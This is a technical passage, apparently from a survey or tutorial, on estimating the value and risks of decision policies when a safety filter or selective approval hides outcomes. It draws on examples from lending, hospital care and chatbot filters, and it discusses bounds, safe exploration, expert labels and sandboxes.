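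In the running example, suppose the model predicts a 20% chance of harm for every sensitive request. Its loss is 0.04 for a harmless answer and 0.64 for a harmful one. With G = 2, the average loss lies between 0.13 and 0.21, but the average over the worst quarter lies between 0.39 and 0.64. The second range is about three times as wide, although both use the same log and assumption.

As with the earlier bounds, more data reduces only the sampling error. In Mansouri's simulations with G = 2, going from 1,000 to 100,000 records reduced the average interval width from 0.61 to 0.15, while the part due to hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095.

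### Tests on loans

Mansouri compared three models for predicting default on 390,644 applications to the lender LendingClub from 2012, of which 53,367 had become loans with a known result. On those loans alone, a regression that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest CVaR for the worst 5%, at 0.661. But its estimated CVaR for all applicants, even with G = 1, was 0.813, the worst of the three models. An ordinary regression had 0.805, and a model based on decision trees had 0.733.

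However, 180,903 of the applications (46%) had a credit score below 660, and none of these had become loans, which amounts to a hard block. The estimates for these applicants come from extending a regression to people unlike any borrower in the data, as Mansouri acknowledges.

In a better test, Mansouri used only loans with known results, hid about 55% of those results in 20 different ways, with a true G of 3, and checked the bounds against the full data. Without an allowance for sampling error, the bounds contained the true CVaR in 11 to 14 of the 20 cases, depending on the model and the tail. With a rough allowance, they contained it in 19 or 20. When the assumed G was below 2, the unadjusted bounds never contained the true CVaR.

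The assumption also affected how often the analysis picked the wrong model. With G = 1, it ranked all 120 pairs of models and got 16 wrong. With G = 3 and the worst 5%, it ranked 37 of 60 pairs, all correctly, and left the other 23 unranked. For a decision about safety, leaving some pairs unranked seems better than ranking some wrongly.

### Which hidden outcomes to recover

Sometimes the missing outcomes are recorded somewhere else. For example, a hospital may not know what happened to patients who went to another hospital, but could find out by linking records. If finding each outcome takes time or money, the operator has to choose which ones to look up.

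For a fixed model and cutoff, Mansouri shows that the best order is by

(width of the permitted range for the hidden probability) × (difference in excess loss between the two outcomes) / cost

where excess loss is the part above the cutoff η. A case is worth looking up if its outcome is uncertain *and* would make a difference to the tail. This is unlike the common practice of checking the cases where a model is least sure. A prediction of 50% has the same Brier loss either way, so finding out the result removes no uncertainty about the loss.

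In the experiment with hidden loan results, recovering about 16% of them in this order removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity in the tail risk, compared with 16% when the same number were chosen at random. These figures come from 20 runs that used the tree-based model, the worst 5% of losses and G = 3, and kept the model and the cutoff fixed. In another version, Mansouri retrained the model after each batch of recovered results, and the median width of the range fell from 0.097 to 0.035. The resulting model had slightly lower losses in the tail than one trained on randomly recovered results (0.854 against 0.868) but a slightly higher average loss (0.136 against 0.135).

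This works because the results existed but were hidden. Blocked answers and refused loans have no results to look up. The ranking can help identify which outcomes would be most informative, but getting them requires running some of the blocked actions, which is deliberate exploration and has its own risks.

Where even that is impossible, experts can estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients hospitalized after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody knows whether they would have recovered, because doctors limited treatment or another fatal problem intervened. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance of recovery with continued treatment.

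Models that ranked the known cases about equally well could give very different probabilities for the others, so a test on known cases alone would have missed the difference. Training a model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known cases. Shen and colleagues treat the experts' estimates as evidence of what experts believe, not as outcomes. That seems right, because the experts may share the pessimism of the doctors who limited treatment. Specialists could also review answers that a safety filter blocked, but their judgments would likewise be evidence of what they believe, not outcomes, and they may share the filter's biases.

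### Fairness and accuracy

A filter can also be less accurate for one group of users than for another, or block one group more often. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies the *fairness-accuracy frontier*. An algorithm is on the frontier if no alternative improves fairness or accuracy for either group without making another of these three measures worse. Regulators make a similar comparison when they ask whether a company could have used a less discriminatory method.

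Missing outcomes make the accuracy of every algorithm uncertain, but not necessarily its fairness. If fairness means that both groups get a given decision equally often, the analyst can measure it without any outcomes. To compare the accuracy of two algorithms, the analyst has to assume the same missing outcomes for both, just as comparing policies A and C required using the same q.

The paper's main result for this case requires no assumption about why outcomes are missing. It gives a test of whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, the paper constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

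For example, suppose 90% of requests about household chemicals got an answer, and 10% of those answers did harm. Even if every blocked answer would have done harm, answering all the requests would do harm only 19% of the time. A proposed filter that blocks all such requests is therefore wrong more often than one that allows them. If these requests make up the same share of each group's total, allowing them doesn't change the difference between the two groups' block rates.

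The paper has to assume strict overlap and no confounding to locate the frontier exactly. A hard block violates strict overlap, and a reviewer with hidden information can cause confounding. The October 2026 draft does not yet include an application to real data.

### Models that confirm their own exclusions

The problem gets worse when a model selects which cases get through and is then retrained on their results. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows.

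The proof uses a small example, which we can read as a lender with two groups of applicants, all of whom would repay. Nine tenths of applicants have x = −1 and one tenth have x = 1. The model estimates the chance of repayment as σ(θx), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model and θ ranges from 0 to a maximum B. The lender approves an application if θx is at least 0.

With any θ above 0, the lender approves only the small group. All of them repay, so retraining on the approved loans raises θ to the maximum. If B is 5, the model now gives the large group a 0.7% chance of repaying, when the truth is 100%. No later data will contradict it, because the large group never gets a loan. With results for everyone, retraining would set θ to 0, which gives both groups 50%. (That is still wrong, but it is the best this very simple model can do.)

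The same thing can happen to a filter's risk model if the team retrains it only on answers that got through. Labelling every blocked answer as harmful doesn't solve this and may make it worse. Shen and colleagues describe the medical equivalent, in which researchers record every patient whose treatment doctors stopped as someone who would not have recovered. A model trained on those records largely learns to predict when doctors stop treatment.

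The remedy that Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeps the rejected cases in the training data and gives them a pessimistic loss, based on a range for the probability of each outcome. In the lending example, even the widest possible range, from 0 to 1, leads to a θ of about 0.1 instead of 5, and the large group's estimated chance of repayment becomes 47%. For a logistic model, the distance from the model one would get with all the results is, after one round of retraining, at most

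constant × average over all cases of (width of the range if the case is rejected, 0 if it is accepted)

The model therefore stays closer to the right one when there are fewer rejections or the ranges are narrower. The paper also covers populations that react to the model, such as users who rephrase their requests after a filter changes. In simulated lending with a fairness requirement, the method performed almost as well as retraining on every result.

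It doesn't guarantee that repeated retraining will converge, though, and it doesn't by itself make the filter let blocked actions through. At 47%, the lender in the example still turns down the large group, so the next round of training has no more evidence about them than the last.

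## Collecting the missing outcomes safely

To narrow the range for policy A without stronger assumptions, the operator has to learn something about q, the average reward for answers to sensitive requests. The evidence can come from four places:

| Source | What it reveals | Main cost | Risk of new harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past threshold changes and sharp cutoffs | Real outcomes close to a threshold | Few usable records | None |
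| Random passage of some blocked actions | Real outcomes of those actions | Lost reward when the filter was right | As bad as the action itself |
| Simulation or a sandbox | Effects inside the copy | Building a realistic copy | Low if the copy is really isolated |
| Expert or machine judgement | What a judge expects to happen | The judges' time | Almost none |

### Old thresholds and sharp cutoffs

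An operator who once ran the filter with a different threshold may already have some of the missing outcomes. In the risk-score example, the filter blocks answers above 0.5, and the sensitive requests are split equally between scores of 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose the threshold was 0.7 for a month last year, and answers with a score of 0.6 earned a reward of 0.62. The reward at a score of 0.8 could still be anything from 0 to 1, so q lies between 0.31 and 0.81. A is then worth between 0.721 and 0.771, a range half as wide as the original.

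*Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (Kato and Kaneko, 2020) combines data from successive versions of a policy, even if some versions never took some of the actions. The method makes a doubly robust estimate for each period and can give more weight to the more precise ones. It assumes that the mix of contexts and the rewards stay the same throughout, which an operator can't assume after tightening the filter because of a wave of abuse.

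A threshold that never moved can also help. Requests that score 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly alike, but the filter allows answers only to the first. Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, use this with an *approximate propensity score*:

approximate propensity of a at x = average of π₀(a | x′) over all contexts x′ within a distance δ of x, as δ shrinks to zero

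Away from the threshold, the approximate propensity normally equals the ordinary propensity. At a sharp threshold between two actions, it is one half for each. The analyst picks a small δ, keeps the records that have both actions nearby, and compares the rewards while adjusting for the approximate propensity. Computing it may mean running the old filter on many nearby contexts, which is another reason to keep that filter.

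To value a policy that acts differently far from the threshold, Narita and colleagues assume that the difference between two actions' average rewards is the same in every context. The additive regression made the same assumption, and in the running example it gives the same impossible value of 0.80 for A. Without the assumption, an operator with a sharp threshold can estimate the difference only at the threshold. If answers earn 0.7 just below it and refusals earn 0.5 just above it, the operator has a reason to raise the threshold slightly, but still knows nothing about requests at 0.8.

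The method has the same limit when applied to Mercari, an online marketplace that offered a coupon to the 80% of recent sign-ups for whom a model predicted the largest effect. Across all 89,486 customers, those offered the coupon spent somewhat less than the others. Near the cutoff, the offer appeared to raise spending by 35–92% of the average, depending on δ. These estimates used between 2,758 and 9,602 customers, and with the smallest δ the standard error was larger than the estimate. The results support offering the coupon to slightly more people, but not to everyone.

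Users can spoil such a comparison by rephrasing a request until it scores just below the threshold, because people who do that may differ from people who don't.

### Letting a few blocked actions through

Suppose the operator lets through 2% of the answers to sensitive requests, chosen at random. A log of 10,000 requests then contains 40 such answers. If their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error for q is 0.4 / √40 = 0.063. Since q counts for a tenth of A's value, this contributes a standard error of only 0.006 to that value. The operator can usually tell from this trial whether A is better than B if q differs from 0.5 by more than about 0.13.

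These figures assume that the analyst averages the 40 rewards. Plain IPS instead weights each reward by 0.5 / 0.02 = 25, and the number of answers that get through varies by chance, so the error in this part of A's value would be about 0.010 when q is 0.5.

The trial loses little reward if the worst possible outcome is an ordinary bad answer. Even if q is only 0.1, the 40 answers earn 16 points less than refusals would, or 0.0016 points less per request.

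In *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) limit the risk by having a lender approve only some of the applicants it would normally refuse, and none below a second, lower cutoff. In the risk-score example, the operator could let through answers with a risk score of 0.6 but never those at 0.8. If the reward for answers at 0.6 is 0.62, and rewards change by at most 1 per unit of risk, the reward at 0.8 is between 0.42 and 0.82. Apart from sampling error, A is then worth between 0.742 and 0.762. Without the trial, the same assumption gives a range of 0.74 to 0.78.

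The lender can also try a smaller version of the action, such as a micro-loan. This costs less but corrects the lender's model more slowly, because someone may repay a small loan and default on a large one. Similarly, an assistant could give a partial answer, which might be harmless even when the full answer would not be.

How wide should the random band be? Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, study this for scholarships and customer perks, where people above a band always get the benefit, people below it never do, and a coin decides for those inside. They assume that outcomes follow one straight line with the benefit and another without it, and that half of all people get it. With a share Δ of people in the band, the precision relative to a sharp cutoff is

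1 + 3Δ² · (2 − Δ²)

Randomizing everyone makes each record as informative as four from a sharp cutoff. The loss from giving the benefit to the wrong people grows with Δ², where Δ is the share of people randomized. Randomizing a band with half of the people brings 44% of the possible gain in precision with 25% of the loss from a full trial. A narrow band therefore gains more precision per unit of loss than a full trial, though its total gain is smaller.

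A filter rarely fits the assumption that half the cases get each action. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) finds that other designs have strong advantages when that assumption fails. If the chance of treatment is not allowed to fall as the score rises, at least one optimal design needs only two levels, a low chance below a cutoff and a higher one above it. In a filter, such a design could give the most dangerous requests the same chance of an answer as the mildest blocked ones. It is efficient only if the harm from a mistake doesn't rise with risk, so a hard lower limit like that of Yang and colleagues seems safer.

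### Designing the logging policy

The operator can also choose the propensities of all actions together, to make the later estimate as precise as possible. Douglas and colleagues work this out for IPS with rewards of 0 or 1:

| What the designer knows | Best logging policy |
|---|---|
| Neither the target policy nor the rewards | Every action equally often |
| The target policy only | The target policy itself |
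| Both | Each action in proportion to π(a \| x) · √r(x, a) |
| The rewards and a set of likely target policies | The same, with √(average of π²) in place of π |

The second row protects against the worst case. The square root in the third appears because only rewards of 1 add anything to an IPS sum, so actions that often succeed contribute more of the noise. Suppose two actions succeed 90% and 10% of the time. The best logging policy takes the better action 96% of the time if the target policy takes it 90% of the time, and 25% of the time if the target policy takes it 10% of the time. When the designer has only rough predictions of the rewards, Douglas and colleagues advise pulling the predictions towards the average for that context, and pulling noisier predictions more strongly.

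The choice of policy for collecting data can greatly affect how many records are needed. In one simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 records from a policy that focused on promising items were as informative as 100,000 from a uniformly random policy.

The paper also gives a propensity above which including an action is sure to reduce the mean squared error:

1 / [ r(x, a) · (number of records with context x + 1) ]

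With 2,000 sensitive requests and q = 0.5, this rate is 0.1%. At that rate, the random error in A's estimate and the bias from leaving the answers out are both about 0.05. A trial that lets 2% through is well above that rate.

These designs minimise error and have no separate limit on harm. If q were only 0.1, a logging policy that followed the formula for evaluating A would still answer 31% of sensitive requests, or about 620 out of 2,000. The paper proves that the optimal logging policy earns at least as much as the target policy, but the target may be much more dangerous than the system now in use.

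Other designs add a safety limit. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (2022) requires the logging policy to earn at least a fixed fraction of what a baseline earns, and finds that estimates become more precise as the limit loosens. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) shows that mixing the current policy with random exploration, as in the 2% trial, is safe but gathers less information than a designed policy could.

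Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to many steps. Their method, SCOPE, chooses the data-collecting policy μ that

minimises the variance of the estimate, subject to expected cost of μ ≤ (1 + ε) · expected cost of the target policy

Here harm is scored separately from reward, and a larger ε increases both precision and risk. With ε set to 0 in simulated grid worlds, SCOPE caused about 15% less harm per episode than running the target policy, while a method that ignored safety caused about 60% more. Running the target policy reached a given accuracy with a total harm score of 1,000. SCOPE reached the same accuracy with a score of 425, and the method that ignored safety did so with 880. On five simulated robots, SCOPE reduced harm by between 25% and 58%.

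Setting the cost limit relative to the target policy is the weak point when a safety filter is in use. If only answers to sensitive requests carry a cost, the limit for evaluating A lets the collecting policy answer up to half of them, the same share that A answers. Chen and colleagues chose a relative limit because a fixed one may be impossible to meet. SCOPE also learns the costs from old logs, which contain no costs for blocked actions. When the old data are too thin, the paper recommends running the target policy as a safe backup, but an operator who uses a filter is trying to avoid running that policy.

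Another way to limit the risk, used by Tran-The and colleagues, is to fix the reward estimates for actions with plenty of logged data and run online trials only for the others. If the log covers eight of ten actions well, the loss from exploring grows with √(2T′) over T′ trials. Without the log, it would grow with √(10T) over all T rounds. A second version also skips a trial if no action seems to offer more reward than the old policy earned in that context.

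This method has two problems when a filter has blocked some actions. First, it counts data by action alone. In the running example, the routine requests would make answering count as well covered, so the learner would never test answering on sensitive requests. Second, when the method explores, it picks the action with the highest *plausible* reward, which favors actions nobody has tried. The operator would need to count data by both action and type of request, and cap the number of trials.

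### Rare harms

The 40 answers may be enough to estimate an average, but they can't rule out a rare disaster. If none of them does serious harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious harm is roughly 3 / 40, or 7.5% (the exact figure is 7.2%). To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the operator needs about 3,000 answers without serious harm, which takes 750,000 requests if the same share gets through the filter.

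A severe harm missing from the sample could also reverse the ranking. Suppose the 40 answers earn 0.7 on average, so A looks better than B, but a serious harm would score −5. If such harms occurred at a rate of 7.2%, q would be 0.928 × 0.7 − 0.072 × 5, or about 0.29, and B would be better. The standard error of 0.063 doesn't reflect this risk because the sample contains no such harm. Ruling out a rate high enough to reverse the ranking would take 84 harmless answers with the same average, or about 1,500 if a serious harm scored −100.

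This arithmetic also raises an ethical problem. To rule out a harm rate of p, the operator needs about 3/p trials. If the rate really is p, those trials will cause about three serious harms on average. If even one would be unacceptable, then running that many trials is unacceptable, and running fewer can't rule out a harm rate of p.

Random passage is also wrong when the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk, or when it can't be undone. If harm takes months to appear, or happens where the operator can't see it, the log will record no harm and the trial will make the action look safer than it is. Collecting data safely can also be hard in less extreme cases. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, 2024) considers data collection whose total cost must stay close to that of a known default policy. In some problems, no safe strategy can collect the data efficiently, even one that knows in advance how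 the environment works.

### Judges and simulators

When nobody should run the blocked actions, the operator can ask people or models to predict what would have happened. This is difficult for a long conversation. In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023), a judge must predict the total reward from one step to the end, assuming the target policy takes over after the action in question. The first steps are the hardest to judge because the most can happen after them.

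*APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) used language models instead of doctors. The models used hospital records to predict a patient's potassium or sodium level after a different dose, and a fixed formula turned the level into a reward. The predictions substantially improved estimates when the old and new policies chose very different doses, but adding more predictions stopped helping beyond a certain number. The researchers could check the models' accuracy only on doses that patients had received. This check is more reassuring for potassium, which responds fairly predictably to treatment, than for a blocked chatbot answer.

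Biased judgements do more damage when there are no real outcomes to correct them. *CANDOR* (2024) examines perfect, biased and noisy labels in doubly robust estimation. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) uses labels only in the reward model, so that real outcomes can correct them. With overlap, biased labels then make the estimate noisier but not wrong on average. A hard block prevents this correction because the blocked actions have no real outcomes. If judges overrate answers to sensitive requests by 0.2, A's estimate is 0.02 too high, however many judges there are.

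Even with some real outcomes, more labels aren't always better. For one action in one context, the best number of labels to add is approximately

η · n · (σ² − Δ) / [ 2ε² · n − η · (σ² + Δ) ]

where n is the number of real outcomes, σ² their variance, ε the average error of the labels, Δ their extra variance and η one minus the propensity. The formula applies when Δ is smaller than σ² and the bottom line is positive. Take the 40 real answers, a standard deviation of 0.4, and labels that vary as much as real rewards. If the labels are off by 0.2 on average, the operator should add two of them. If they are off by 0.05, it should add about 145, and below 0.044 every extra label helps. In tests on a synthetic clinical task and an education task with labels from language models, choosing labels on these principles cut the mean squared error by 21% and 11% compared with using none.

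That method averages labels and outcomes. The operator could instead have judges label all 2,000 blocked answers before letting 40 through. The operator would then calculate the average of reward minus label for those 40 and add it to the average label for all 2,000. This cancels any constant error in the labels. If the differences between reward and label have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error for q falls from 0.063 to about 0.03, roughly the same as if 160 answers had been let through.

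Another weakness of having raters score blocked text is that they judge the text and not its consequences. They can see that an answer contains a dangerous instruction, but not whether the user would have followed it or already knew it. If the log's rewards are user ratings, the raters' scores measure something different from those rewards.

A sandbox can show some of the consequences of a blocked action. An operator can run a software agent's blocked command on a copy of the system, with fake accounts and no network, and see which files it deletes. But simulated customers will react to the deletion as their builders expected real customers to. The builders can check those assumptions against logged outcomes, but only for actions the filter allowed.

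### An order of preference

Past thresholds come first whenever they exist, because using them adds no risk. After that, the order depends on how bad the harm could be and whether anyone can undo it:

| Worst plausible harm | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| Minor and reversible, such as an unhelpful answer | Random passage of all kinds of blocked action, with labels to add precision |
| Serious but possible to repair, such as a bad loan | Labels or a sandbox, then smaller versions of the action, then random passage near the threshold with a limit on total losses |
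| Severe or irreversible, such as an injury | A sandbox and expert judgement, with no random passage |
| Catastrophic | The same, with the filter left in place whatever the estimated average |

In the last two rows, the operator can still compare policies that will stay behind the filter, because that comparison doesn't depend on q. For policies that would run without the filter, the operator can report bounds and check whether the decision would change only if a judgement or simulation were badly wrong. An operator who can't tell which row a harm belongs to should use the more cautious row, because a small trial is unlikely to reveal the mistake.
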